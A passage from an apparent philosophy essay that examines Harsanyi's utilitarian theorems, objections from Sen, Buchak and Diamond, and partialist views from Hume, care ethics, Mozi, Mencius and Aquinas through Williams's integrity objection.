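Both problems arise because a position's weight depends on how it ranks among all the others, and the chooser behind the veil ranks different people and different tosses in a single list. Harsanyi's average avoids both problems because every position keeps the same weight whatever else is on the list, so averaging over people first gives the same result as averaging over tosses first.

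Buchak could confine the veil to policies with certain results, which are the only ones her article considers. She would then need another rule for real policies, and Nebel shows that the obvious candidates also fail. If we apply the weights to people first and then to tosses, we sometimes choose a policy that everyone likes less, and if we reverse the order, we sometimes choose one that is sure to turn out worse. Nebel's argument is strong against using the veil to derive extra concern for the worse off from cautious rules for individual choice. He doesn't claim to have refuted that concern or those rules themselves.

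In a later reply, *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) points out that Buchak's argument depends on a version of Harsanyi's assumption that you have an equal chance of being anyone. A follower of Rawls has no reason to grant that assumption.

### The same sum without a veil

Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a second argument, the aggregation theorem, in which nobody imagines being anyone else. It has three premises:

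1. How good a gamble is for each person follows the four conditions, so we can give each person a utility scale.
2. How good a gamble is for society also follows them.
3. If two gambles are equally good for every person, they are equally good for society.

Harsanyi proved from these premises that an outcome's social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃, plus a constant that doesn't affect comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive version of the proof that is easy to apply to policy P. Let V(9, 9, 0) be the social value of P, and set V(0, 0, 0) to zero.

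Start with two coin flips. In the joint flip, heads gives the first two people 9 each and tails gives them both 0. In the separate flip, heads gives 9 to the first person only and tails gives 9 to the second person only. The third person gets 0 throughout. Each person faces exactly the same gamble in both flips, so by premise 3 the flips are equally good for society. By premise 2 society values a flip at the average of its two results, so

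½V(9, 9, 0) + ½V(0, 0, 0) = ½V(9, 0, 0) + ½V(0, 9, 0)

and therefore V(9, 9, 0) = V(9, 0, 0) + V(0, 9, 0). The value of both people's having 9 is the value of the first person's having it plus the value of the second person's having it.

The weights come from the way we built the scales. For the first person, a life worth 9 is as good as a 90% chance of a life worth 10, and the other two people have 0 either way. So V(9, 0, 0) is 0.9 times V(10, 0, 0). If w₁ is a tenth of V(10, 0, 0), then V(9, 0, 0) is 9w₁. The same reasoning gives 9w₂ for the second person, so P is worth 9w₁ + 9w₂. Q is worth 5w₁ + 5w₂ + 5w₃.

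The proof assumes that people's lives can vary independently, so there is a possible outcome in which only the first person has 9. Harsanyi did not state this assumption explicitly until 1992, but it does little harm in a theory about all possible outcomes.

An egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, should object to the comparison between the two flips. The joint flip is certain to leave the first two people equal, while the separate flip is certain to leave one of them with 9 and the other with nothing. She will therefore prefer the joint flip, even though neither person has any reason to care which flip takes place. She has to give up premise 3, and with it the idea that what is good for society depends only on what is good for the people in it. Harsanyi thought that idea worth keeping because he saw no room in ethics for the separate interests of a state or a culture.

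### Where equal weight comes from

The three premises don't determine the weights. The weights don't even have to be positive, so a society that got worse whenever the third person's life improved could satisfy all three premises. If we add the premise that a gamble is better for society when it is better for someone and worse for nobody, the weights must be positive, but they can still be unequal. If the third person has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, P is worth 18, Q is worth 20, and society should choose Q. A mother who gives her own child double weight in every calculation satisfies the premises, just as a utilitarian does.

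Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the weights equal by adding a principle of impartiality, on which swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. V(9, 0, 0), V(0, 9, 0) and V(0, 0, 9) are then equal, so all three weights are the same and P comes out better, by 18 to 15. The principle also presupposes that we can compare one person's level of well-being with another's.

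A partialist can reject the principle and say that, from her point of view, an outcome in which her daughter has the good life is better than one in which a stranger has it. Or she can accept the principle as a claim about which outcomes are better but deny that it tells her what to do, as Nagel does with Sidgwick's principle about importance. Harsanyi's theorems only rank outcomes, so they give her no reason to think that the right act is always the one with the best outcome.

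### Whether the numbers measure well-being

The numbers in Harsanyi's sum represent people's choices between gambles. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure well-being, which is what utilitarians want to maximize.

Suppose that the numbers in P (9, 9, 0) and Q (5, 5, 5) are amounts of well-being measured in some other way, and that everyone is cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. P's total utility is then 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and Q's is about 6.7, so Harsanyi's theorem ranks Q higher, although P contains more well-being. With this curve, his sum becomes a form of prioritarianism, because a unit of well-being adds more to the total when it goes to someone who has little. Sen complained in 1986 that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" and so could not show that social welfare was the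 sum of such utilities.

Weymark added that the summing itself depends on a choice of numbers. If we replace each person's utility *u* with *e* to the power of *u*, the new numbers rank her possible lives in the same order, and multiplying them together ranks societies exactly as adding the old ones did. So the fact that we can rank societies by adding utilities doesn't show that morality is about addition.

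One way to close the gap is to assume that a gamble is better for someone whenever it gives her more expected well-being, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis. Utility would then rise in a straight line with well-being. Oddly, the hypothesis also implies that a 50% chance of doubling all the well-being in your life and a 50% chance of losing it all would be exactly as good for you as keeping what you have. The philosopher John Broome admits that this looks implausible at first. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending the hypothesis indirectly. Given impartiality, everyone's utility must depend on well-being in the same way, so the same attitude to risk must be right for everybody, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary one to pick. This gives the hypothesis some support, but a cautious person could fairly reply that risk neutrality may be reckless even if it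 favours neither caution nor risk-taking.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves calls the objection that Harsanyi confused well-being with another quantity "a semantic storm in a teacup". She thinks "well-being" did not already refer to a definite quantity. In her analogy, we can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" might mean twice the volume or twice the length of a side. Well-being seems to be similar. We could measure it by how many years of one life are worth a year of another, or by counting the smallest improvements in pleasure that a person can notice, and these methods can give different answers. On her view, Harsanyi's use of gambles was another way to make a vague idea precise.

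Her defence is least convincing against the classical utilitarians' own theory of value. Bentham and Sidgwick thought that pleasures have definite sizes, whether or not anyone gambles with them. If they were right, Sen's objection stands. If Greaves is right, Harsanyi has his sum of well-being, but it commits us to less than it seems to. A person's move from 0 to 5 then matters exactly as much as a move from 5 to 10 only in the sense that she is willing to gamble one against the other. The sum still has the substantial and, to many people, unexpected implication that a society's attitude to inequality should match its members' attitude to risk, so people who are cautious about their own lives should want a more equal society.

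Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen more directly by supplying the independent concept he asked for. They begin with a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and has no view about risk. They then suppose that she can extend her ranking to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Her ranking of riskless outcomes must now match both the sum of well-being and a weighted sum of the utilities that represent people's preferences over gambles. Under some technical conditions, this is possible only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with that person's well-being. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being.

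Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights may still be unequal. One can also challenge their assumption that the old-fashioned utilitarian can extend her ranking. Suppose everyone would rather have 4 units of well-being for certain than flip a coin for 9 or nothing. A utilitarian who maximizes expected well-being prefers the flip, because 4.5 is more than 4, and so contradicts everybody's preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof implies that if people are cautious in this way about well-being, no method of extending her ranking will satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises. Sen could therefore say that they have assumed the point at issue. They claim only to answer his criticism, not to establish utilitarianism.

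### Fair chances

Harsanyi's premises also support policy P by a shorter argument. Suppose the government adopts P and draws lots to decide who gets the 0. Each person then has a two-thirds chance of 9, for an expected utility of 6, so all three prefer the draw to a certain 5 under Q. If everyone prefers an option, it is better for society, so the draw is better than Q. Impartiality implies that the draw's three possible results are equally good, and independence implies that a gamble among equally good results is as good as any one of them. So P is better than Q even if an official picks the person who gets 0.

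The economist Peter Diamond objected to this last use of independence in 1967. When two patients have an equal claim to a single kidney, most people think a hospital should toss a coin rather than simply pick one of them. But if society ranks gambles by expected utility, and the outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, tossing a coin is no better than picking. If Diamond is right that it is better, one can hold that drawing lots under P is better than Q, and that Q is better than letting an official choose the loser.

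Some public institutions seem to reflect the value he had in mind. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, lists random tax audits, calls for jury service and the Vietnam draft lottery among American policies that give people equal chances but different outcomes. He adds that democracies more often insist on treating people the same in the end, as when those with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. A utilitarian can explain the lotteries without giving up independence, because lotteries prevent favouritism and leave less resentment.

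That explanation fits a draft board better than a hospital with a single kidney to allocate, because nobody may ever learn how the hospital decided. The utilitarian can say instead that losing a fair draw and being passed over by an official are different outcomes, so independence does not require us to treat them alike. But then she has to say whom the unfairness harms. If it makes the loser's life go worse, it lowers the loser's utility, and the sum can include it. If it is bad without being worse for anyone, then something matters besides people's well-being.

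### Which premises carry the conclusion

Harsanyi's conclusion still approximately holds if his third premise is relaxed slightly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2026) considers a decision maker who sometimes goes against unanimous preferences, but never by more than ε on her own scale. He proves that her valuation of every option lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum of individual utilities. If ε is 1 and the nearby sum gives everyone a weight of 1, her values for P and Q can each be off by half a unit, so P's lead of 3 can shrink to no less than 2. She could value the two policies equally only if ε were at least 3. So a mild egalitarian who accepts expected utility ends up close to a utilitarian. Nascimento's proof assumes expected utility, so it doesn't answer Buchak or Diamond.

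Harsanyi's conclusion that we should add up people's welfare depends most on the premise of expected utility. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that his theory requires precise probabilities as well as precise comparisons of people's welfare, and that we often have no idea what the probabilities are. Marcus Fleming showed in 1952 how to derive a sum without using probability. Given some technical assumptions, it is enough to accept that when an act affects only two people, everyone else's situation makes no difference to whether it is an improvement. But Fleming's sum is just as compatible with giving extra weight to the badly off, and without gambles we can't appeal to neutrality about risk to rule that out.

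The aggregation theorem leads to the same sum without the veil, so the veil matters less than its fame suggests. If society ranks options by expected utility and respects unanimous preferences, it must add up individual utilities. Showing that these utilities measure well-being requires either Bernoulli's hypothesis or Greaves's view of what "well-being" means. Giving everyone equal weight requires a separate assumption of impartiality, either that someone behind the veil has an equal chance of being anyone or that swapping people's places does not change how good an outcome is. Harsanyi started from this assumption, and partialists dispute it.

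## The case for beginning with the people we are attached to

Sidgwick and Harsanyi both begin with equal concern for everyone and then ask how far this allows a mother to favor her own child. Many partialists instead argue that moral concern starts with particular people and that a decent concern for strangers grows out of it. On their view, the mother doesn't need an impartial justification for putting her child first, and they would think less of her if she felt no inclination to do so.

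### Hume on sympathy

David Hume worked out much of this view in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He thought that moral judgments come from feeling rather than reason, and that we feel for other people through sympathy, by which he meant the passing of emotions from one person to another. In the chapter *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he compared people to strings wound to the same tension, so that when one moves the rest move too. We can know another person's pain only by inferring it from its signs or causes, and the idea of it becomes so lively that it turns into a feeling of our own. Hume said that merely watching the preparations for a terrible operation, such as the heating of the irons, would fill him with pity and terror.

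Hume saw an apparent objection to his theory that moral approval comes from sympathy. We sympathize more with friends than with strangers, and more with countrymen than with foreigners, so the theory seems to imply that we should approve of a good character in England more than of the same character in China, and we don't. He answered that we correct for distance in morals as we do in vision. A beautiful face gives less pleasure at twenty paces than close up, but nobody says that it has become less beautiful. A man may feel more warmly towards his own faithful servant than towards Marcus Brutus without thinking the servant more admirable, because he knows that he would love Brutus far more if he were equally close to him. If we each judged only from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another, so we learn to judge from "steady and general points of view". Hume admitted that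 we often correct what we say without changing how we feel.

Hume's common point of view takes in far fewer people than Sidgwick's point of view of the universe. In *Of goodness and benevolence*, Hume observes that generosity seldom reaches beyond a person's friends and family, or at most his country. Knowing this, we judge a man's character by how he affects the people in the "narrow circle" in which he moves, such as whether he is a safe companion, an easy friend or an indulgent father. To judge a father in a distant city, I set aside my own interests and sympathize with his children and neighbours, not with everyone in the world whom his money might have helped. Any other observer can do the same and reach the same verdict, so our judgment is impartial even though we approve of a man who favours his own friends and family.

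Hume thought that our ordinary measures of duty come from the order of our affections. A man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins, and his cousins more than strangers. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, Hume argued that no act can be virtuous unless human nature supplies some motive for it besides the wish to be virtuous. For example, we blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows a lack of natural affection. Hume found no comparable motive behind universal benevolence. He accepted that any creature's misery affects us when we see it up close, but denied that anyone feels a "love of mankind, merely as such". An Englishman in Italy feels friendship for another Englishman, and on the moon he might feel it for any human being, but only because of their connection to him. Vitz, a Hume scholar, takes him to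 mean that benevolence can reach any conscious, thinking creature but is stronger towards those with whom we have a connection. A utilitarian will deny that what people usually feel can settle what they ought to do.

Hume admitted in *Of the origin of justice and property* that partial affection also causes trouble. He called the love of family noble but thought it almost as dangerous to a large society as selfishness, because every household wants the same scarce goods for its own members. Our untrained moral feelings don't correct this partiality, because although we blame a man who cares about nobody outside his family, we also blame one who prefers a stranger to them. Hume concluded that the remedy had to be a convention. People notice that their own families do better if everybody leaves everybody else's possessions alone, and they begin to do so without promising anything, as two men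 in a boat begin to row together. The resulting rules protect the possessions of friends and strangers alike, even when this requires a judge to take money from a poor man and give it to a rich one.

So partialists can explain why we want impartial courts, since people with partial affections have good reason to set them up. But the explanation works best for people who can help or harm one another. A convention among neighbours gives them little reason to care about a distant child who has nothing to offer them.

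Utilitarians can also quote Hume. In a note to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he wrote that nature has "wisely ordained" that private ties should usually prevail, since without a limited object our affections would be "dissipated and lost". He added that we correct the resulting inequalities by a standard based chiefly on general usefulness. He defended patriotic statesmen on similar grounds, saying that mankind does better when each person serves his own country than when people pursue vague ideas about the good of the species. Both passages justify partiality by its usefulness, as a utilitarian like Sidgwick would. But if partiality is good because it is useful, it should give way whenever a parent could plainly do more good elsewhere. Partialists can find better support in the *Treatise*, which judges a person's character by its effects on the people nearby.

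### Care and empathy

The psychologist Carol Gilligan revived the emphasis on relationships with *In a Different Voice* (1982). She was responding to Lawrence Kohlberg, who ranked people's moral reasoning in stages, with universal principles at the top. In one of his test cases, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that would save his wife's life. Jake, who is eleven, says Heinz should steal it because a life is worth more than money. Amy, also eleven, worries about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison, and thinks the couple should talk to the druggist and find another way. Her answers scored a full stage below Jake's on Kohlberg's scale. Gilligan argued that Amy was thinking about how the people involved could go on depending on one another, which is a different kind of reasoning from Jake's and not a poor attempt at his.

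Nel Noddings went further in *Caring* (1984), basing ethics on the relation between one who cares and one who receives care. Caring in her sense means giving someone close attention, and it is complete only when the other person responds. Nobody can have that relation with millions of people. Noddings concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, since she could do so only by abandoning people she was already bound to. That conclusion seems a reason to doubt the theory, because a donation can keep a child alive even if the child never learns who sent it. Noddings later gave concern for distant people a larger place, as a source of our sense of justice.

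Slote (2010) notes in *Précis of “The Ethics of Care and Empathy”* that many care ethicists see their view as a supplement to other theories. But in his 2007 book, he argued that care can account for all of morality, including political morality. He holds that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of the empathic concern that a fully developed person would have. Such a person feels for strangers, so indifference to a famine is wrong, but she feels more for her family and for people in immediate danger. Slote asks us to imagine choosing between rescuing trapped miners and spending the same money on safety equipment that would save more miners in the future. Most people would rescue the trapped miners, and he thinks leaving them there would show a lack of normal human feeling.

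This explains why Slote claims that a degree of partiality is morally better than doing what utilitarianism requires, and not just an acceptable lapse from it. The mother in the earlier example can give her child 10 units of well-being or two strangers 16. If she passes over her child without any distress, something is missing in her. But she could feel her child's need fully and still decide, miserably, that the strangers should have the help. Slote would have to say that fully developed empathy would have stopped her. A utilitarian will ask why we should call empathy fully developed when it is still so much weaker for one child than for another.

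IAI's *The danger of ethics without empathy* reports a blunter objection from the philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who think that empathy leads to worse choices because it fixes our attention on a handful of people. The article contrasts this with Adam Smith's view that we recognize other people's suffering as suffering only because it makes us suffer too. Smith's view could be true without supporting Slote's. We may learn from empathy that pain matters without judging how much each person's pain matters by how strongly we empathize with them, just as we learn about houses by looking at them but don't conclude that the distant ones are small.

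### Mozi and Mencius

Chinese philosophers were arguing about this more than two thousand years before Hume. Mozi, who lived in the fifth century BC, blamed war and robbery on people who care only about their own family or state. He wanted them to practise *jian ai*, usually translated as impartial or inclusive care, and to regard other people's families as they regard their own. Scholars disagree about whether he meant strictly equal concern for everyone.

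Mozi answered critics who called impartial care impractical by describing a soldier who is leaving for a battle from which he may not return and must leave his parents, wife and children in someone's care. One candidate believes in looking after a friend's family as if it were his own. The other thinks that idea absurd and doesn't feed his friends when they are hungry. Mozi said that nobody would be foolish enough to choose the second man, not even someone who had always spoken against impartial care, and he concluded that the critics' choices contradict their words.

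The soldier's choice does seem obvious, but he makes it for a partial reason, wanting the best for his own family. Like Parfit's two parents, he shows that people with special attachments can gain when others look beyond their own. Mozi also left out the guardian most soldiers would prefer, a loyal friend who gives the children special care because they are his friend's. A strictly impartial guardian with one bag of rice would have to give it to the hungriest family in the district, which might not be the soldier's.

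Mencius, a follower of Confucius who lived in the fourth century BC, said that Mozi's doctrine amounted to having no father. His fullest reply concerns a Mohist named Yi Zhi, who held that care has no degrees, though in practice it begins with one's parents. Yi Zhi had given his own parents a lavish burial, although Mohists disapproved of such expense. Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that a man loves his neighbour's baby as much as his brother's. He added that Heaven gives things one root and that Yi Zhi had given them two. On one common reading, the two roots are the family feeling that motivated Yi Zhi and the argument that gave him his doctrine, and Mencius thought that motivation and doctrine should both grow from the feelings we already have.

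Mencius wanted people to extend those feelings beyond their families. He said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, with no thought of winning the parents' favour or a good reputation. He also told the story of King Xuan of Qi, who saw a terrified ox on its way to be sacrificed and ordered his men to replace it with a sheep he had not seen. Mencius praised the impulse and told the king to extend it to his subjects, whose suffering he had overlooked. He said people should honour the old and cherish the young in their own families, then do the same for those in other families. The extension comes in degrees, with affection for kin, humaneness towards people in general, and a more sparing kindness towards animals.

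Mencius's account of how people learn to care is more believable than one in which a king starts with everyone. But it doesn't settle how far that care should extend. If the king's pity for an ox can grow into concern for peasants he has never met, a utilitarian may ask why it should stop growing while it is still weaker than his love for his son. Mencius could answer that a son and a peasant call for different kinds of response, but he would then need a claim about what the two relationships require, as well as one about where the feeling began.

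### The order of love

Christian writers had a similar disagreement. In *The City of God*, Augustine described virtue as rightly ordered love, by which he chiefly meant loving God above created things. In *On Christian Doctrine*, he wrote that we should love all people equally but, since we can't help everyone, should attend first to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closer to us, as if by lot. Yi Zhi and most utilitarians could accept this view.

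Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, thought that we should love the people closer to us more, not just help them more. In his view, relatives come first in some matters, fellow citizens in civic affairs and fellow soldiers in war. But he thought need could change this order, so that a person should help a stranger in extreme need before his own father if his father's need is less urgent.

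J. D. Vance, the US vice president and a convert to Catholicism, brought these ideas into the news in January 2025. He told Fox News that it was an old and very Christian idea to love your family first, then your neighbour, your community and your fellow citizens, and only after that to turn to the rest of the world. He said much of the far left had reversed this order. When the former British minister Rory Stewart criticized him on X, Vance told people to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love", and asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to his own children as to a stranger thousands of miles away.

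On 10 February Pope Francis sent a letter to the American bishops about the administration's mass deportation programme. Without naming Vance, he wrote that Christian love is not "a concentric expansion of interests" that gradually reaches other people and groups. He said we find the true order of love by meditating on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and on a love that builds a fraternity open to everyone.

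Most people would answer Vance's question as he did, and so would Aquinas. But stronger duties to one's children don't mean that foreigners must wait until every citizen is satisfied, and Aquinas's example of the father and the stranger rules that out. Francis was right that the Samaritan didn't ask whether the wounded man belonged to his people. The parable is less helpful to a utilitarian, because the Samaritan helped a man he met on the road, and nothing in the story implies that he should love his own children no more than other people's. Francis's sentence about concentric circles also counts against Mencius, who thought that good people extend their concern outwards by degrees, though he wanted it to reach everyone.

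### Three accounts of what justifies partiality

Modern partialists try to explain what justifies extra concern for a friend or a child. Lange (2022), in *The ethics of partiality*, surveys their answers and distinguishes permissions to favor people close to us from duties to do so. A permission lets you give 2 units of happiness to an old friend instead of 5 to a stranger, but helping the stranger wouldn't be wrong either. A duty requires you to put the friend first. Duties to people close to us also tend to demand more than duties to strangers. A parent may have to risk her life to pull her own child from a river, though she wouldn't have to do this for a stranger.

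Some philosophers explain these duties by more general ones, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and protecting people we have made dependent on us. Others think partiality needs its own explanation, and they look for it in the agent's projects, in the relationship, or in the person she cares about. Their answers differ in a case like this one. Nora and Ed have been close friends for thirty years. Over the past year, without any quarrel, Nora has lost interest in him and filled her time with other things. Ed is now in hospital. A visit from Nora would do him 5 units of good. If she spent the afternoon with a lonely stranger on his ward instead, it would do the stranger 8.

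Bernard Williams suggested that some projects are so central to a person that they give her life its meaning. If these projects are what justify partiality, Nora has no special reason to visit Ed, because he no longer has a part in anything she cares about. Yet many people would say she is letting him down. Lange illustrates the general difficulty with a drummer, who may practise when he could be doing more good, but who wrongs nobody if he gives up drumming. So projects seem to explain permissions better than duties. Defenders can answer that a friendship is a joint project, which one friend can't simply drop, or they can explain duties in some other way.

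Niko Kolodny and Diane Jeske both trace our reasons for special concern to the relationship itself. Kolodny thinks that friendship is valuable for its own sake and that this makes special concern for a friend appropriate. Jeske holds that relationships give us reasons directly, without our having to derive them from the relationship's value. On either view, Nora's boredom doesn't undo her thirty years of friendship with Ed, so she still has a reason to visit him.

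Simon Keller agrees that Nora has a reason but thinks it comes from Ed himself. A good friend at a bedside thinks about the patient, not the friendship, and Keller finds it hard to believe that we are systematically wrong about our reasons in such cases. On his account, the friendship is a background condition that makes Ed's needs a reason for Nora in particular. Suppose Ed would recover better if he moved abroad to live with his sister, which would end the friendship. If the friendship is valuable for its own sake, as Kolodny holds, Nora seems to have at least some reason to persuade him to stay. On Keller's account, the friendship gives her no such reason. Keller seems closer to the way a good friend thinks, though Kolodny can reply that valuing a friendship mostly means caring about the friend for his own sake.

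The difficulty for Keller is that the stranger on the ward matters just as much as Ed does. Lange reports the worry that if only a relationship can turn someone's needs into reasons for us, strangers have no claim on us. A mixed account avoids this, because both men's needs give Nora reasons, and her history with Ed strengthens the reasons his needs give her. If that history doubles the weight of his needs, Ed's 5 counts as 10 and outweighs the stranger's 8. This is probably the most plausible account, but it brings back the problem of choosing a multiplier.

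Families raise a further problem, because nobody chooses their parents. Lange describes the complaint that it is unreasonable to impose demanding duties on a grown son who never agreed to them. Some partialists reply that such duties resemble contractual ones. Others accept that people can have duties they didn't choose. Utilitarians can't rely much on this complaint, because nobody agreed to a duty to maximize everyone's well-being either.

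### Race and nation

If a mother may favour her child because he is hers, a white employer could use the same reasoning to defend favouring white applicants because they are "his". Racists often talk about race as a kind of extended family. Partialists therefore need to say which relationships count, and feeling closer to someone can't be the test.

The most direct reply is that sharing a feature with someone is not the same as having a relationship with them. Lange and Brandt, in *Partiality, Asymmetries, and Morality’s Harmonious Propensity*, picture people as standing at different moral distances from us, with a history of significant dealings, such as confiding, cooperating and helping, bringing them closer. Two white people who have never met have no such history, so they are strangers. Kolodny similarly argues that a long relationship matters because it consists of encounters that would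 each call for some response on their own. One kindness calls for gratitude and thirty years of kindness call for much more, but sharing a skin colour with someone calls for no response, however many people share it.

An employer would be wrong to favor an applicant even if the applicant were his son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. At home she may put her own children ahead of everyone else's, while treating the five alike. On the committee she has to judge the candidates on merit. Partialists can accept both her partiality at home and her impartiality at work, because the committee is the kind of impartial institution that Hume thought people with partial affections would want.

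Bigots also go beyond favouring their own side. For Lange and Brandt, strangers are the neutral point, and only someone with whom we have a bad history can fall below it. A racist puts people below it who have done nothing to him. Lange and Brandt's example of a bad history is a colleague, Ann, who has publicly and unfairly disparaged your spouse's work. They think you may refuse to help her with her project, and are perhaps obliged to refuse. But enmity can easily spread this way. Ann wronged your spouse rather than you, and if your children may then hold it against her children, a feud is beginning. Lange and Brandt argue that morality tends to preserve good relationships and dissolve bad ones, which should count against passing a grudge on.

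A shared history isn't enough to justify partiality. Members of a racist gang may have spent years risking their lives for one another. Partialists who require a relationship to be valuable can say that the gang's isn't, or that whatever is good in it gives no one a reason to help with its crimes. The same test lets them approve of Black Americans who supported one another under segregation, since those people shared a struggle against injustice and not just a skin colour. But a partialist can't get this test from attachment, because gang members can be as attached to one another as anyone. To say why the gang's purpose is bad, she has to appeal to what it does to outsiders. She must therefore accept that outsiders matter whether or not she is close to them, though not that they matter equally.

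Nations are a harder case because most citizens of a large country never meet, though they obey the same laws and pay for one another's schools and pensions. This cooperation could justify giving a pension to a citizen but not to a foreigner. It is a much weaker justification for leaving a foreigner in danger, because her claim to safety doesn't depend on having contributed.

Axtell, in *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology*, is less confident that philosophers can draw these lines in advance. He discusses the Confucian scholar Tu Weiming, for whom each wider circle of concern is both an achievement and a place where people get stuck. People who get beyond egoism may stop at nepotism, and those who get beyond nepotism may stop at ethnocentrism or an aggressive nationalism. The philosopher Peter Goldie adds that the same generosity to a child can look admirable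 or unfair, depending on how the giver treats other children. Axtell points out that people seldom recognize such biases in themselves, so he wants ethics to draw on research into the mistakes people typically make when they sort others into "us" and "them". This is good advice, and it applies to the partialist's own tests, because someone who wants to favour his own group will easily convince himself that it has a valuable shared history.

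### People who have no one

Even innocent friendships can leave outsiders worse off. Samuel Scheffler developed this objection, and Lange illustrates it with a society of three people, A, B and C, who at first owe one another the same duties. A and B then become friends, which gives them the pleasure of each other's company and a special claim on each other's help. C has neither, and he also loses the occasional favours that A and B used to do for him and now do for each other. When A can help only one person, she helps B. Her duty to B may sometimes even override something she owes to C.

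Partialists often answer that A owes C no less than before, and simply owes B more. This is true when C is the only one in trouble, since A must still pull him out of the river. But suppose that B and C are both drowning and A can reach only one. Before the friendship, she might have tossed a coin, giving C an even chance. Now she saves B, and C has no chance. Her duty to C may be stated in the same way as before, but it protects him less.

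The objection does not show that A and B should not have become friends. C can make friends too, and even while he has none, he may prefer a world in which friendship is possible. But this is little comfort if illness or prejudice keeps him alone for life. The objection is even stronger when the advantages are material, because rich people tend to have rich relatives. A rich family that fulfils its special duties by passing on money, contacts and places at good schools adds to what its children already have.

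One reply is to limit what people may do for those they love. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift argue in *Family Values* (2014) that parents may favour their children in ways that a loving family life requires. This permits reading bedtime stories, even though it gives some children a lasting advantage over others, but not paying for an elite private school, because parents and children can be just as close without it. The line is hard to draw in some cases, but it allows a partialist to support inheritance taxes and well-funded public schools while still putting her own child first.

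Taxes can also pay for a lifeguard, a nurse or a home visitor to help whoever needs it, including C. That would make up for much of the practical help he lacks, but it can't give him someone who would choose him over a stranger. A partialist thinks being chosen like that is one of the best things in life, so they have to regard C's lack of it as a serious loss.

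## The objection that utilitarianism overlooks the separateness of persons

Critics can object that each person is a separate individual with one life to lead, and that utilitarians lose sight of this when they add up everyone's well-being. This objection doesn't depend on giving family or friends a special place in morality. A utilitarian must be ready to give up her own projects whenever maximizing total well-being requires it. Utilitarianism can also let others take everything from a person for other people's benefit, and the total doesn't show that the loss was all hers.

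### George and Jim

In separate essays in *Utilitarianism* (1973), J. J. C. Smart argued for the theory and Bernard Williams argued against it. Williams used two imaginary men to develop the half of the objection that concerns agents.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such scruples and will probably do the research faster.

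Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty local people, picked at random, as a warning to protesters. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one of the prisoners himself. If he accepts, the captain will free the other nineteen. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners are begging Jim to accept.

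Williams thought that a utilitarian must tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and must find both answers obvious. He considered the answer wrong for George but probably right for Jim. Venkatesh points out in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* that Williams later denied that he was trying to refute the theory by counterexample. His complaint was about how utilitarians reach their answers. They hold people just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so it makes no difference in itself whether Jim or Pedro does the killing. Williams called this negative responsibility and saw it as an extreme form of impartiality. Many people agree that a harm is no worse when it falls on me than when it falls on you, but utilitarians also hold that it is no worse when I cause it than when you do.

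The integrity objection builds on this idea:

1. Happy people are usually absorbed in something other than their own happiness, such as another person, a cause or a career. Williams called the more serious of these involvements commitments.
2. When a utilitarian decides what to do, his own commitments count only as one source of satisfaction among everyone's.
3. Which act produces the highest total depends on what other people want and do, including people like Pedro.
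4. So a utilitarian must be ready to give up a project he has built his life around whenever other people's projects tip the total against it.

Williams thought it absurd to ask this of anyone. In his view, a man who complied would no longer act on his own convictions and would become a channel for turning everyone's wants, including his own, into the best outcome. Williams called the demand an "attack on his integrity", meaning that it separates a man from his own actions.

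A utilitarian may reply that George's distress counts too, so George should refuse the job if it would make him miserable enough. But George would be distressed because he thinks the work is wrong, and if taking the job would do more good overall, a utilitarian must regard that belief as mistaken. Williams asked whether distress of this kind should count at all. He imagined a prejudiced majority who can't bear the sight of a harmless minority. If their discomfort counts in full, it might justify removing the minority. If the utilitarian ignores it because it rests on a mistaken view, the utilitarian should ignore George's distress for the same reason. Either way, the utilitarian treats George's conviction as at most an unpleasant feeling, while George takes it to be a judgment about what he ought to do.

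This is a good account of what the utilitarian's reasoning leaves out, but it doesn't show that George should refuse. If he mainly wants the world to have fewer chemical weapons, he should take the job and work slowly. Refusing makes sense only if he is committed to having no part in the work himself, and the people whom the weapons might kill could fairly ask why his not taking part matters so much. Deep commitment alone can't justify an act, since the captain may be just as devoted to his government.

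### Projects that depend on other people

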